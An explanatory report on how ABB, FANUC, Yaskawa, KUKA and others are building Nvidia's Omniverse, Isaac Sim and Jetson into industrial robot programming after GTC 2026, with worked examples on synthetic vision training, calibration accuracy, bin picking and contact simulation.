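# Industrial robot makers' adoption of Nvidia Omniverse and Isaac at GTC 2026

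## What the robot makers announced in March 2026

In March 2026 Nvidia, the American chipmaker, announced that four of the largest industrial robot makers were building its simulation software into their tools for writing and testing robot programs, and its small Jetson computers into the controllers that drive their robot arms. The four were FANUC and Yaskawa of Japan, ABB Robotics of Switzerland and KUKA of Germany. Nvidia made the announcement at GTC, its annual developer conference, which ran from 16 to 19 March in San Jose, California. Universal Robots, a Danish maker of light arms that can work beside people, and FieldAI, a Californian company whose software steers many kinds of robot, also announced related work at the conference.

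Nvidia calls the field Physical AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through robots, vehicles or other machines. The aim is for engineers to do in simulation much of what they now do on the factory floor, from laying out equipment to teaching robots to cope with variation. Little of this was on sale in March. ABB's main product was due in the second half of the year, and several other pieces had no release date.

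### How a factory programs a robot today

For decades engineers have programmed industrial robots by recording waypoints with a teach pendant, a hand-held control unit, as *Location-Independent Robot-Assisted Finishing Using Digital Twins and Extended Reality* (2026) recounts. The engineer steers the arm through the waypoints and records each position, and the controller later replays the sequence. This requires someone who knows that robot model to stand next to the robot, and a complicated part with many waypoints takes a long time. Some robots let an operator push the arm through the motion by hand, which takes less skill, but production still has to stop.

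Offline programming lets engineers program a robot on a desktop computer. ABB's software for this is RobotStudio, and FANUC's is ROBOGUIDE. RobotStudio includes a virtual controller, a software copy of the robot's controller that computes the same motions as the real one. An engineer can use it to check whether the arm will reach a point before the robot is installed.

A robot also has to work with the other equipment in its cell, such as conveyors, grippers and sensors. A programmable logic controller, an industrial computer, usually switches everything in the right order. During commissioning, engineers install, connect and adjust all this equipment until it runs. In virtual commissioning, they first test the robot program and the cell in simulation. *Multi-Agent Framework Leveraging Knowledge Graphs for Virtual Commissioning Models* (Diekmann, Nitzler and colleagues, 2026) describes this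 as an established but laborious way to reduce effort and risk. The control program and the moving 3D model are in separate engineering tools. Even with better graphics and physics, experts still have to match the program's variables to the model's simulated sensors and actuators, largely by hand.

The same paper distinguishes a virtual commissioning model, which engineers use before the equipment exists, from a digital twin, which stays synchronised with a running machine. Robot makers use "digital twin" more loosely, for any virtual copy of a robot, cell or site that should behave like the real one. A buyer who expects live data from the line should ask which sense a supplier means.

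When a product changes, much of the robot's programming has to be redone. Even collaborative robots, which makers sell with simplified programming screens, still need significant manual adjustment after minor changes to a product or process, according to *Automating Manual Tasks through Intuitive Robot Programming and Cognitive Robotics* (2026). In *Retrieval-grounded robot program generation and simulation-based correction via Model Context Protocol*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked through an example in RobotStudio. A simulated arm with a suction cup picked up boxes 100 mm tall and released them with the cup's reference point 40 mm above the box top. The team then switched to boxes 200 mm tall and kept the old release height. The code was still valid and every target was within reach, but the reference point was now 60 mm inside the box, and the box did not come off the cup. A language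 model wrote the team's robot programs, but a human programmer could easily make the same mistake.

Stacking the taller boxes on a different pallet caused more problems. Two attempts at a 14-box pyramid failed because some positions were out of reach. In a third, the robot placed six boxes before a wrist joint went out of range. None of these faults were apparent from the program's text. If they had occurred on a real line, production would have stopped while someone corrected them.

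Lighting is a separate problem for robots that use camera images, whether to find parts or as input to a policy, the learned function that turns sensor readings into the next action. A robot that only replays stored waypoints can work in the dark. *RoboLight* (2026) describes tests of Diffusion Policy, an imitation learning method that trains a policy to reproduce recorded human demonstrations. The researchers changed the colour, direction or intensity of the light in three tasks. Colour changes lowered the success rate most consistently, and the pattern of errors suggested that the robot was misjudging where objects were. Installing a new lamp above the line can therefore require new images, retraining and more tests.

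Simulation helps only to the extent that its results hold on real equipment. Engineers call the difference between a robot or model's simulated and real performance the sim-to-real gap.

### What each Nvidia tool does

Nvidia laid out its chain of tools in *From Simulation to Production*, a guide it published during the conference week. The chain starts with a 3D scene described in OpenUSD, an open file format and framework that engineers use to move a robot cell between programs. They convert the design drawings of the robot, gripper and parts to OpenUSD. The scene can also hold the robot's joints, the sensors and the lights.

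The Omniverse libraries are Nvidia components for rendering, physics and sensor simulation that other companies build into their own programs. An ABB customer, for instance, would keep using RobotStudio and might never open an Nvidia application.

Isaac Sim is Nvidia's open robot simulator, built on those libraries. In their survey *NVIDIA Isaac Sim*, Gao, Pagnucco and colleagues (2026) count up to 50 ready-made robot models and more than 20 types of sensor in the simulator. One of the survey's four authors is an Nvidia employee. Engineers use Isaac Sim to test robots and to make synthetic data, training data that comes from simulation or a generative model instead of recordings of the real world. The simulator stores the position of every object in the scene, so it can mark each object's outline and distance in an image without a person labelling anything. A script can also change the lamps,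 textures and camera angles from one image to the next. This is the main hope for solving the lighting problem, because a vision model trained under many kinds of light should be less sensitive to a new one.

Isaac Lab is Nvidia's framework for training policies in simulation, described in its 2025 technical paper *Isaac Lab*. It is used mainly for reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy through trial and error to raise its score on a task. Graphics processors run thousands of copies of the task at once, and Nvidia claims that robots learn in days what would take years in the real world. Nvidia released version 3.0 in early access at GTC.

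Nvidia offers two families of AI models alongside the simulators. Cosmos models generate and vary synthetic scenes, reason about images and simulate the results of actions. GR00T, an open vision-language-action model, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers can train it further for their own tasks.

The last link is Jetson, a family of small computers that run AI models on or beside a robot. Running a trained model at the machine instead of in a data centre is called edge inference.

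Few adopters need the whole chain. Checking a layout requires the scene, the physics and an accurate virtual controller. Training a camera to recognise parts also requires synthetic images. Isaac Lab is useful mainly when the robot has to learn its movements.

### From ABB's announcement to the conference

ABB Robotics (2026) made the first announcement on 9 March, a week before GTC, saying that it was integrating the Omniverse libraries into RobotStudio. The product, RobotStudio HyperReality, was due to reach customers in the second half of 2026. Selected customers were already testing it, and Foxconn was running a pilot in consumer electronics assembly. ABB described the sim-to-real gap as a mismatch between simulated and real lighting, materials and environments. It claimed to bridge the gap with "up to 99 percent accuracy" but did not define what that percentage measures. Nvidia published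 a companion post with the same release window. Some later coverage described the product as if it were already available, including *3 robotics trends from NVIDIA GTC 2026*, in which Wessling (2026) wrote that ABB had "released" HyperReality.

On 16 March, Nvidia (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA and Global Robotics Leaders Take Physical AI to the Real World* that FANUC, ABB Robotics, Yaskawa and KUKA "are integrating" Omniverse libraries and Isaac simulation frameworks into their virtual commissioning software, and Jetson modules into their controllers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in his keynote that the simulation work was meant to get robots into manufacturing lines "all over" (Manufacturing Dive, 2026). The release names no product for any of the four integrations and gives no dates. It also carries a notice that many of the products and features in it "remain in various stages"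 and that Nvidia will offer them "on a when-and-if-available basis".

The four companies' own announcements differ a good deal, and FANUC's is the closest to Nvidia's account. FANUC America's *FANUC Accelerates Physical AI in Industrial Robotics, Leveraging NVIDIA Technologies* (2026), which also appeared on 16 March, covers ROBOGUIDE with Isaac Sim and Omniverse as well as Jetson. FANUC had already shown the simulation work at a robot exhibition in Tokyo in December 2025. Part of this work was ready to use, with a wide range of FANUC robots available as OpenUSD models in Isaac Sim.

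KUKA's *From Lab to Factory Floor* (2026), which followed on 19 March, introduces KUKA AMP, a software layer between AI models and machines, but doesn't mention Omniverse, Isaac or Jetson. Yaskawa appears to have published nothing on the subject that month. The only March entry in its news list, *Global Press Release* (2026), is a notice about an acquisition by a subsidiary, so Nvidia's statement is the only March source for Yaskawa's involvement. Yaskawa Motoman's undated product page, *Physical AI*, offers some support. It says the simulator for the company's MOTOMAN NEXT robots "works alongside" Isaac Sim, which is a claim of compatibility and therefore weaker than a claim of integration.

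*NVIDIA Ecosystem Accelerates Real-World Physical AI Deployment* (Tidwell, 2026) contrasts FANUC, which wants to carry simulated results over to the production line, with Universal Robots, which is working on the shortage of training data. Universal Robots launched the UR AI Trainer, developed with the data company Scale AI. At this station, a person guides one robot, a second robot copies the motion, and the system records movement, force and images (Universal Robots, 2026). Nvidia's software was used in a separate demonstration, a virtual version of the trainer's smartphone-packing task in Omniverse and Isaac Sim.

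FieldAI (2026) sells autonomy software rather than factory arms. The software is for robots on construction, mining and energy sites, where conditions can change by the hour and a single model of the scene would not stay accurate. FieldAI uses Omniverse NuRec, an Nvidia library, to turn sensor data the robots gather as they work into 3D reconstructions, then trains and tests its policies in them. A factory robot cell, by contrast, usually starts as a set of design drawings.

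The table sets out where each product stood in March 2026.

| Company | Product | Nvidia tool | Who made the claim | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABB Robotics | RobotStudio HyperReality | Omniverse libraries | ABB Robotics and Nvidia | Planned for the second half of 2026; selected customers testing |
| ABB Robotics | OmniCore controller | Jetson | ABB Robotics and Nvidia, in conflicting terms | Being assessed, according to ABB; being integrated, according to Nvidia |
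| FANUC | ROBOGUIDE | Isaac Sim, Omniverse libraries | FANUC America and Nvidia | Shown in December 2025; no release date |
| FANUC | Robot models for simulation | OpenUSD, Isaac Sim | FANUC America | Available |
| FANUC | Robot controllers | Jetson | Nvidia; FANUC America wrote only of use with its robots | Planned; no date |
| Yaskawa | None named | Omniverse libraries, Isaac, Jetson | Nvidia only | Under way, according to Nvidia; no date |
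| KUKA | None named | Omniverse libraries, Isaac, Jetson | Nvidia only | Under way, according to Nvidia; no date |
| KUKA | KUKA AMP | None named | KUKA | Shown |
| Universal Robots | UR AI Trainer | None named for the physical station | Universal Robots | Launched and shown |
| Universal Robots | Virtual training demonstration | Omniverse, Isaac Sim | Universal Robots | Shown |
| Universal Robots | Synthetic data generation | Physical AI Data Factory Blueprint, a reference design for producing training data | Universal Robots | Being assessed |
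| FieldAI | Site reconstruction and policy training | NuRec, Isaac Sim, Isaac Lab, Cosmos | FieldAI and Nvidia | Partly in use, with further integration under way |

### The figure of two million robots

Nvidia said the four makers had "a global install base exceeding 2 million robots", under a heading about validating the world's largest robotic fleets. That figure covers all the makers' robots that customers have installed. Nvidia did not say how many of them use Omniverse, Isaac or Jetson.

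The four makers' combined total covers many years of sales, and nearly all of the robots must have left the factory before the integrations Nvidia was announcing. KUKA reports more than 550,000 installed robots, and Nvidia's *Japan’s Market Innovators Bring Physical AI to Industries* puts Yaskawa's shipments at more than 600,000. Together that is about 1.15 million, which leaves at least 850,000 or so for FANUC and ABB if the combined total is right.

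The four companies' customers operate the two million robots, although The Decoder's *GTC 2026* (2026) reported that the companies themselves "operate" them. Each customer would have to decide separately whether to adopt the new tools.

ABB plans to offer HyperReality to its 60,000 RobotStudio customers, a rough guide to how many could adopt it after release. The only early users ABB and Nvidia named in March were Foxconn and Workr, a Californian company that supplies robots to small and medium-sized manufacturers.

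## Building a virtual robot cell in ABB's RobotStudio HyperReality

ABB intends HyperReality to let an engineer build a robot cell once in RobotStudio, then use that model both to check the robot's movements and to train the cameras that guide it. It does not appear to have gone on general sale by early December 2026, so the best sources on the workflow are ABB's and Nvidia's pre-release descriptions and demonstrations.

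In one example cell, an arm picks small metal brackets out of a tray and fits each one into a housing. The brackets lie at slightly different angles, so a camera above the tray has to locate each one.

### Modelling and exporting the station

The engineer first places design models of the arm, gripper, tray and housing in what ABB calls a station, then writes the program that moves the arm. RobotStudio has supported this kind of work since 1998. According to ABB's *Closing the ‘Sim-to-Real’ gap*, conventional simulators model reach, paths and collisions accurately, which is enough for many traditional jobs. ABB says RobotStudio also plans paths automatically and lets users walk around the cell in virtual reality.

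Digital twins have been a poor place to train machine vision because they lacked accurate textures, reflections and changing light, Mark Ruth, an engineering manager at ABB, explained at the 2026 Automate trade show. Bacidore reported his remarks in *How ABB and NVidia Omniverse fix digital twin blind spots*. Their graphics are good enough for a person to judge a layout, but a camera has to recognize real parts, such as a bracket with glare, scratches and a shadow that moves with the lamp.

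The Omniverse libraries add those things. ABB divides the resulting model into three layers:

- The product layer holds the part's shape, manufacturing tolerances, material, surface texture and weight.
- The photometric layer holds the lamps, reflections, shadows and the camera itself.
- The robot layer holds the arm's mechanical structure, dynamics, sensors and control logic.

RobotStudio exports the station to Omniverse as a USD file, the file type of OpenUSD. According to Nvidia, the file contains robots, sensors, lighting, kinematics and parts. The kinematics describe how the arm's joints connect and move, and the exported arm could not move without them. Rendering images from the correct viewpoint also requires the camera's exact position and lens.

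ABB has already released a smaller version of this export. ABB Robotics' *Release Notes for RobotStudio 2026.2* (2026), for a build dated 27 May, list USD as a new format for saving geometry. The function needs its own licence, and only one of the three USD file variants, .usdz, can include textures. The notes mention geometry and textures but not joints, sensors or lamps, so engineers using this export today will probably have to add those by hand in Isaac Sim.

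Exports can also lose data without anyone noticing. The same release fixed a separate function for exporting path planning data, which had been omitting tool names and the list of robot links that might collide. The engineer should therefore check the exported bracket cell's units, joint limits, tool position and camera position before rendering anything.

It is unclear whether the export only goes one way. Nvidia and Bacidore both describe a station that leaves RobotStudio for another environment, while ABB describes a single synchronised environment. If it does only go one way, someone who moves the tray in RobotStudio has to export the station again, or the images will show the old layout. Buyers can check by asking ABB to demonstrate a layout change.

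### Driving the virtual robot with real firmware

A controller's firmware is the built-in software that turns a program's instructions into motor commands. It determines how hard the arm accelerates and how far it cuts the corner between two waypoints. Many simulators only approximate this motion. In the bracket cell, a simulator that gets the corner wrong might show the gripper clearing the tray wall when the real gripper would hit it.

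ABB's virtual controller runs the same firmware as its physical controllers, so paths and cycle times should match closely. According to the RobotStudio release notes, certain errors, typically in conveyor tracking, can also trigger a protective stop in the virtual controller, as they would in a physical one. For painting robots, however, the function that copies a real system into a virtual controller produces a working copy only if the user first sets the paint equipment's signals to simulated.

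In its March announcement, ABB Robotics claimed to be the only robot manufacturer with a virtual controller that runs the same firmware as the hardware. The announcement includes no comparison with rivals to support this, and some rivals' products appear to contradict it. KUKA sells OfficeLite, a virtual controller that runs KUKA's own system software on a PC. Universal Robots distributes URSim, a simulator that runs the control software from its arms. FANUC's ROBOGUIDE also includes a virtual controller. The idea is also old. In the 1990s, carmakers and robot makers agreed on an interface, Realistic Robot Simulation, to let simulation programs use the robot makers' original motion software.

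ABB might defend the word "only" on a strict reading, for instance if its rivals change more of their software to make it run on a PC, but it does not make that argument in its announcement. ABB's longer article says only that "many" simulation tools approximate the robot's motion, and its product page repeats the firmware claim without calling it unique. The two companies' March announcements also quote Deepu Talla, Nvidia's head of robotics, differently. In ABB's version he refers to ABB's "unique virtual controller technology", while Nvidia's version omits "unique".

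The firmware match is a strength of RobotStudio, but probably not unique to it. A buyer choosing between suppliers would learn more by running the same program on each maker's virtual and physical controllers and comparing the cycle times and recorded joint positions.

### Rendering images that prepare a camera for the factory

Once the virtual arm is moving, the software can render labelled images of what the camera above the tray would see. A vision model would learn very little from thousands of copies of the same image, so the engineer sets a range for each property of the scene, and the software draws new values from those ranges for every image. This technique, called domain randomization, removes misleading patterns from the training images. If the lamp always shines from the left, every bracket has a dark right edge, and the model may learn to look for that edge instead of the bracket.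 When the lamp moves between images, the bracket's shape is a more reliable clue than the dark edge.

Five lamp settings, four surface textures, three colours, six camera angles and 20 tray arrangements give 5 × 4 × 3 × 6 × 20 = 7,200 different images. But if all five lamp settings are white light from overhead, the model is still trained on only one kind of lighting, however many images the engineer renders.

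The table gives a realistic source of variation for each property in the bracket cell, and the fault likely to appear if the training images leave out that variation.

| Property | What changes in the factory | Likely fault if the range is too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Evening sun, a replaced lamp, the shadow of a passing worker | The camera misses brackets at certain hours |
| Texture | Oil, scratches, a new surface finish | A whole batch of good parts goes undetected |
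| Colour | A different alloy or coating, or warmer light | The model confuses brackets with the tray |
| Camera angle | A knock to the mount, or a new bracket for the camera | The model reports positions that are slightly off, and the gripper catches an edge |
| Part position | Tilted, overlapping or upside-down parts | The arm makes failed picks as the tray empties and the parts slide about |

*Synthetic Training of Vision Models in Digital Twins*, a presentation by ProjectBinder engineers Polymenidis and Telkamp, describes how the engineering company trained vision models on synthetic images of boxes. Varying the lighting, the background, and the boxes' orientation and placement made the models much better at handling new scenes. When trained on too little data, the models made unstable predictions and often missed boxes or reported ones that were not there.

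A wide range is not enough if the images are unrealistic. Real cameras add noise and blur, and a model trained only on crisp renderings may rely on edges that the real camera does not capture. Ranges can also be too wide. If half the training images show bright purple brackets floating above the tray, much of the training is spent on scenes that will never occur, and the model may become more likely to mistake a stray reflection for a part.

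These mistakes are easy to miss before installation, because test images from the same simulator leave out the same conditions. A model could find nearly every bracket in new synthetic images and then fail on the first oily batch. The engineer should therefore base the ranges on the factory, by measuring the light on different shifts and photographing parts from several batches, and then make them somewhat wider than the measured variation. The *RoboLight* tests suggest an especially wide range for the colour of the light. The engineer should also keep some of the real photographs out of training and use them to test the model.

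### Repeatability and absolute accuracy

Even if the camera locates the bracket correctly, the arm still has to reach it, and a robot that performs very well under traditional programming can perform worse than expected at this step.

Repeatability is how closely an arm returns to the same place each time it repeats a movement. Absolute accuracy is how close it comes to a position given as coordinates. An arm that always stops 8 mm to the left of its target, varying by only a few hundredths of a millimetre, has excellent repeatability and poor absolute accuracy.

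An operator using a teach pendant sets each position against the real bracket. The arm then just has to return to those positions, so only its repeatability matters much. A program written in simulation takes its coordinates from the model instead, so every difference between the model and the physical arm causes a positioning error.

If the base joint is off by an angle θ, a tool at distance r from the joint's axis is displaced by about r × θ, with θ in radians. An error of 0.5 degrees (0.00873 radians) therefore displaces a tool 1 m away by about 8.7 mm, and one 2 m away by about 17.5 mm. In practice, the error is a sum of smaller ones, including joint offsets, links that are slightly longer or shorter than in the drawing, and bending under load.

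Running the real firmware in simulation does not remove this error. Even when the virtual and physical controllers send the same command, the physical arm will stop 8.7 mm away if its base joint is off by half a degree.

ABB's remedy is a calibration option called Absolute Accuracy. This kind of calibration involves measuring the individual arm in many positions, working out how it differs from the nominal design, and having the controller correct for the differences. ABB claims that this reduces positioning errors from 8–15 mm to around 0.5 mm. An error of only about 0.03 degrees at the base joint would produce a 0.5 mm error 1 m away. The March announcement and ABB's longer article do not give the arm's reach or load for either figure, so a buyer should ask for the actual arm's calibration results, measured in the part of the cell where it will work.

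Even an error of 0.5 mm is too large for some jobs. If the bracket has a 5.0 mm pin that must enter a 5.1 mm hole, a perfectly centred pin has 0.05 mm to spare on each side, a tenth of that error. The tray, the housing and the bracket's position in the gripper add further errors. A bevelled edge around the hole may guide the pin in, but without one the pin will usually land on solid metal.

Such a fit needs sensing at the point of assembly. One option is a second camera that views the pin and the hole together and measures the gap between them. The arm then makes a short corrective move, and most of its coordinate error cancels out over that short distance. Another option is a force sensor at the wrist. The arm presses the pin lightly against the surface and moves it in a small spiral until the resistance drops.

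ABB presents the 0.5 mm figure as precise enough for high-precision work such as electronics assembly. That is reasonable for laying a part in a loose recess, but for a tight fit, calibration only brings the pin close enough for a sensor to guide it the rest of the way.

### From trained model to production line

Before installing anything, the engineer runs the whole task in simulation. The virtual camera takes an image, the vision model locates the bracket, and the virtual controller moves the arm. The engineer repeats this under many conditions and then transfers the robot program and the vision model to the real cell. The ABB Robotics product page also describes training robots in simulation to copy demonstrated tasks, including with vision-language-action models, but a cell that only has to find brackets does not need this training.

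The physical robot needs a vision system to run the trained model. ABB's is OmniCore EyeMotion, which ABB Robotics says works with third-party cameras and sensors on any robot that has an OmniCore controller. American Machinist's *Training, Deploying, Optimizing AI-Powered Robotics* (2026) reports that in October 2026 ABB added AI Robot Trainer, which links image capture, model training, deployment and later improvement in one workflow. ABB designed AI Robot Trainer for integrators and automation partners, and says they will not need experts to build models from scratch. A buyer who plans to use both products should check whether AI Robot Trainer accepts HyperReality's labelled images directly.

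At Automate, ABB demonstrated moving from simulation to a real arm. Its GoFa, an arm designed to work beside people, picked parts from a bin with a Photoneo 3D sensor and an OnRobot gripper. According to Bacidore, the real robot "seamlessly replicated" the camera triggers, part detection and paths from the virtual cell. This is good evidence that the steps can work together on one cell in an exhibition hall. Bacidore does not say how many picks the arm attempted or missed, so the demonstration provides little evidence of how reliable the cell would be over a month of factory shifts.

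The last step is to return production data to the simulation. ABB and Nvidia describe this loop, which they call "Real2Sim2Real", in a joint white paper with contributions from AsiaInfo, Deloitte and SKAI Intelligence. ABB was distributing the paper by July. The companies recommend using synthetic images to look for vision problems during design, then using data from the running line to correct the digital model.

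The bracket cell might save every image that led to a failed pick. Suppose most of the failures come in late afternoon, when low sun reflects off the tray. The engineer adds low, warm light to the range, renders new images, retrains the model and repeats the earlier tests to check that the new version still finds brackets at noon. If the images show that the camera found the bracket but the arm missed it, the engineer should check the calibration of the arm and camera instead of retraining the model. ABB Robotics writes that operational data "continuously refines and improves" the digital model, but does not explain how much of this is automatic.

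### Release, price and hardware

When ABB announced the white paper, it still planned to release HyperReality in the second half of 2026 and said that trials with selected customers had been successful. Bacidore, reporting from Automate, called the software a "tech preview". In late August ABB's product page still listed the main functions, including photorealistic simulation, synthetic data generation and model training, under the heading "coming to RobotStudio". ABB does not appear to have announced a general release by early December, though it may have supplied the software to more customers without publicising it.

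The August product page gave no price or hardware requirements either. It is unclear whether HyperReality will come with an existing RobotStudio subscription or need a separate licence. USD geometry export needs a separate licence, so HyperReality may need one too.

Ordinary RobotStudio has modest requirements. In its release notes, ABB specifies Windows 11, at least 8 GB of memory and a good gaming graphics card from any leading vendor, and advises against paying extra for a professional card. HyperReality will probably need more. It relies on Nvidia's RTX rendering, so a PC with another maker's graphics card is unlikely to be enough unless ABB offers the rendering as a cloud service. It is safer to wait for ABB's specification before buying computers for HyperReality.

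Upgrading RobotStudio itself may also take some work. The 2026 versions run on a newer software platform, .NET 10, and cannot load add-ins until their developers convert them. Most users also need an account under ABB's new licensing system. A factory that depends on an old add-in, such as one for palletising, should test it long before HyperReality arrives. It can also start building its stations and photographing its parts now, since neither task requires HyperReality.

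Staff will need new skills, because few people who can program an ABB arm have also trained a vision model or set up realistic lighting in a 3D scene. *ABB Robotics Launches Blueprint For Physical AI Education At NVIDIA GTC Berlin* (Automation World, 2026) describes a programme of training, certification and research that ABB aims at the shortage of industrial AI skills. ABB presented it at GTC Berlin, Nvidia's European conference, which opened on 21 October (Liang, 2026, *Nvidia's Berlin keynote highlights AI scaling challenges in Europe*). Before paying for a certificate, an employer should ask whether candidates have to get a model trained on synthetic images working on a physical robot.

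## Simulating contact and loose parts with FANUC's ROBOGUIDE and Isaac Sim

ABB's integration mainly improves simulated camera images. FANUC's also simulates what happens when the gripper touches something, which matters when parts lie loose in a bin, jam in a hole or bend. FANUC built its integration in stages between December 2025 and May 2026.

### From imported motions to a live link

RoboticsTomorrow's *FANUC Introduces Enhanced, Next-Gen ROBOGUIDE Robot Simulation Software* (2025) covers version 10 of ROBOGUIDE, which added virtual reality. The software uses the same control algorithms as FANUC's real robots, but it was weaker at predicting how a heap of loose parts would behave.

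At the International Robot Exhibition in Tokyo in December 2025, FANUC imported motions made in ROBOGUIDE into Isaac Sim, where a simulated arm repeated them in a photorealistic factory. In *ROBOT New Technology* (2025), FANUC promised that combining the two programs would "perfectly reproduce" the real robot's operation. It also promised Isaac Sim models of its robots, with payloads from 3 kg to 2.3 tonnes.

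Many of those models were ready by 16 March 2026, when FANUC America issued a press release. The release added little about the ROBOGUIDE link except that it would let manufacturers simulate entire production lines.

FANUC (2026) took a larger step on 15 May, when it announced that the two programs now communicate continuously. It planned to show the new version at its own exhibition that month, along with a robot that folds T-shirts and another with a Jetson Thor computer. The undated product page *ROBOGUIDE and NVIDIA Omniverse* lists the link with Isaac Sim as "now available" but gives no price. Existing ROBOGUIDE files will work without changes, according to the page.

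### Choosing which program to work in

FANUC offers two ways to combine the programs. In one, the user works in Isaac Sim while ROBOGUIDE runs in the background. When the user presses a key on a teach pendant, either virtual or physically connected to ROBOGUIDE, ROBOGUIDE calculates how a FANUC controller would move the joints, and the arm in Isaac Sim makes that movement in real time. The user can also record positions, run whole programs and check the results, so a technician who knows the pendant can start teaching before the robot arrives.

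This mode suits jobs that depend on the surroundings or the sensors, such as checking what a camera will see or training a policy. FANUC also recommends it, together with Isaac Lab, for cables, insertion and assembly. The robot models alone are not enough for accurate timing. Without ROBOGUIDE, Isaac Sim drives the arm with its own simulated joint motors, and the motion depends on how well they are tuned.

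In the other mode, the user stays in ROBOGUIDE while PhysX, Nvidia's physics engine, runs in the background to calculate how objects move and collide. FANUC recommends this mode for bin picking, where a robot takes randomly piled parts out of a container. The product page does not mention PhysX, so a buyer should confirm which version of ROBOGUIDE includes it.

If a clamp holds every part in the same place, ROBOGUIDE is enough by itself, and realistic physics would mostly add setup work.

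### Bin picking in simulation

Suppose a factory wants a robot to empty a deep bin of steel castings that weigh 0.5 kg each. The engineer first drops virtual castings into a virtual bin, and PhysX calculates how they fall, knock together and settle. Repeating the drop from different starting positions produces a different pile each time. Making these piles with real castings would take hours of reloading.

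ROBOGUIDE's 3D vision function then finds the castings in the pile. In a real cell, FANUC's vision system compares the 3D sensor's data with the part's design model, according to FANUC America's *iRVision 3D Guidance*. Shiny metal often leaves holes in real 3D scans, so the engineer should compare a few scans of real castings with the simulated ones before trusting the detection rate.

Next, the software chooses a casting. On real cells, according to FANUC America's *iRVision Bin Picking*, one function keeps a list of every part the camera has found, and another calculates where to grip each one. If the gripper would hit the bin or another part, the software looks for a different path.

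Sometimes no path exists, for instance when a casting lies flat against the wall and leaves no room for the gripper's finger. The simulation should predict this well if its models of the bin and gripper are accurate, because it is a matter of geometry. Other failures appear only during the lift, when the casting slips out or drags along a neighbour it is hooked under. Predicting these takes good physics as well as good geometry.

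FANUC says the simulation can reproduce a robot failing to extract a part and picking another instead. The engineer still has to decide what the robot does when every remaining casting is out of reach, such as taking a new image from another angle, stirring the pile or calling an operator. The program also needs a limit on repeated attempts, or the robot may keep trying the same stuck casting.

Picking order can also matter. Vision Systems Design's *Robotic Bin Picking System at Penna Flame Picks Large, Heavy Industrial Parts* describes a FANUC robot that unloads heavy parts with a magnet. The magnet has to touch a flat spot on each part, and removing parts in the wrong order can make the rest of the load unstable. A simulation that treated all visible parts as equally good picks would miss this risk.

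Running the test with and without the camera helps identify why picks fail. In an earlier bin-picking test with a KUKA arm and a suction gripper, Nvidia took the parts' positions directly from the simulator. Because those positions are exact, any failed pick must come from the grip or the path. But such a test will overstate the success rate of a real cell, where the camera also makes mistakes.

### What to measure on real parts

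The result of a simulated lift can depend on the friction coefficient alone. Suppose two gripper fingers each press on a 0.5 kg casting with 15 N. Friction can hold up to 2 × μ × 15 N, where μ is the friction coefficient between finger and casting. Lifting the casting with an upward acceleration of 5 m/s² takes about 7.4 N. If the casting is dry and μ is 0.4, the grip can hold 12 N and the lift works. If oil lowers μ to 0.15, the grip can hold only 4.5 N, less than the casting's weight of 4.9 N. A simulation with the dry value would show a reliable cell even though the real robot would drop nearly every oily casting.

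The table covers the four quantities most worth measuring before a bin-picking study.

| Quantity | How to measure it | How an error shows on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Place a part on a plate covered in the finger material and tilt it until the part slides; μ is the tangent of that angle. Repeat with oily parts. | Parts slip from the gripper, or real piles are flatter or steeper than simulated ones |
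| Mass and balance | Weigh parts from several batches and find the point where each one balances | Parts swing or twist in the gripper and hit the bin on the way out |
| Shape tolerance | Measure the largest and smallest parts, including burrs and casting seams | Parts tangle or wedge together, and the camera matches them poorly |
| Gripper compliance (how far it gives under load) | Push the closed fingers sideways with a known force and measure how far they move | The fingers bend into neighbouring parts, or the part ends up off-centre |

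Design files rarely contain these values, though they can supply the geometry. PTC (2026), the American company that makes the design program Onshape, announced a direct connection from Onshape to Isaac Sim on 17 March. The engineer defines a gripper's joints once in Onshape, and the simulation updates whenever the design changes. FANUC America planned to use the connection to simulate robot systems earlier in the design process.

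PTC has since demonstrated AI agents that fill in missing physical properties. According to Onshape, one agent infers a part's friction, density and bounciness from rendered images. These estimates are reasonable starting values, but the agent cannot tell from images of a clean design model how much oil will be on the casting.

Ready-made models need checking too. In October 2026 Nvidia opened SimReady Central, a library of more than 2,000 models with properties such as mass, joints and collision shapes. Bailey (2026), in *Build a Robot Pick-and-Place Simulation with SimReady Assets*, used such models to make a virtual Universal Robots arm move a drinks can. A Korean review of the tutorial, *SimReady 에셋으로 Isaac Sim에서 UR17G 팔이 캔을 옮기는 픽 앤 플레이스 만들기* (2026), found that the gripper's joints had passed their PhysX checks, but that the PhysX test of gripping and lifting an object had been skipped.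 The can also started in a fixed position, and the robot used no camera. Someone planning a bin-picking cell would have to run the skipped test with their own parts.

### Why contact is harder than free motion

A robot arm moving through air follows its controller's commands, and the air barely affects it. When the arm pushes a pin into a hole, a shift of a tenth of a millimetre can raise the force from zero to enough to jam the pin. The pin may touch the hole in several places at once, sticking at one and sliding at another, and each contact affects the others.

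A physics engine calculates all this in small time steps. The default in Omniverse is 60 steps per second, according to Nvidia's *Simulation Management*. A gripper moving at 0.5 m/s travels 8.3 mm per step, so it could pass straight through a thin part without the engine detecting a collision. PhysX reduces this risk by creating contact points shortly before two surfaces meet. Nvidia's *Advanced Collision Detection* explains that the force at those points rises smoothly as the objects move closer, because a sudden force would make them jitter unless the time steps were tiny.

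In the simplest model, a contact acts like a spring, and the force equals the stiffness times the depth to which the objects overlap. With a stiffness of 50,000 N/m, a sideways push of 5 N sinks a pin 0.1 mm into the wall of its hole. That is twice the 0.05 mm gap on each side of the pin in the earlier bracket example, so the simulated pin might slide in at an angle that would jam a real one.

Making the contact ten times stiffer cuts the overlap to 0.01 mm but requires shorter time steps. For a basic step-by-step method, the longest stable step is 2√(m/k), where m is the moving mass and k is the stiffness. A 0.1 kg part needs at least 354 steps per second at the original stiffness and about 1,120 at ten times that stiffness. With longer steps, the part overshoots further each time until it flies off.

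PhysX uses more stable methods, so this exact limit does not apply, but very stiff settings still cause problems. Nvidia's *Known Physics Limitations* lists stiff joint motors working against other constraints as a typical cause of instability, and recommends shorter steps and more calculation within each step. Both slow the simulation, which is a serious drawback when a policy needs millions of attempts.

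PhysX has an optional stabilisation pass for simulations with long time steps, but Nvidia's *PhysX Configuration* warns that it corrupts the force readings from simulated contact sensors. A robot that finds a hole by touch would then learn from false readings, even though the animation might look normal.

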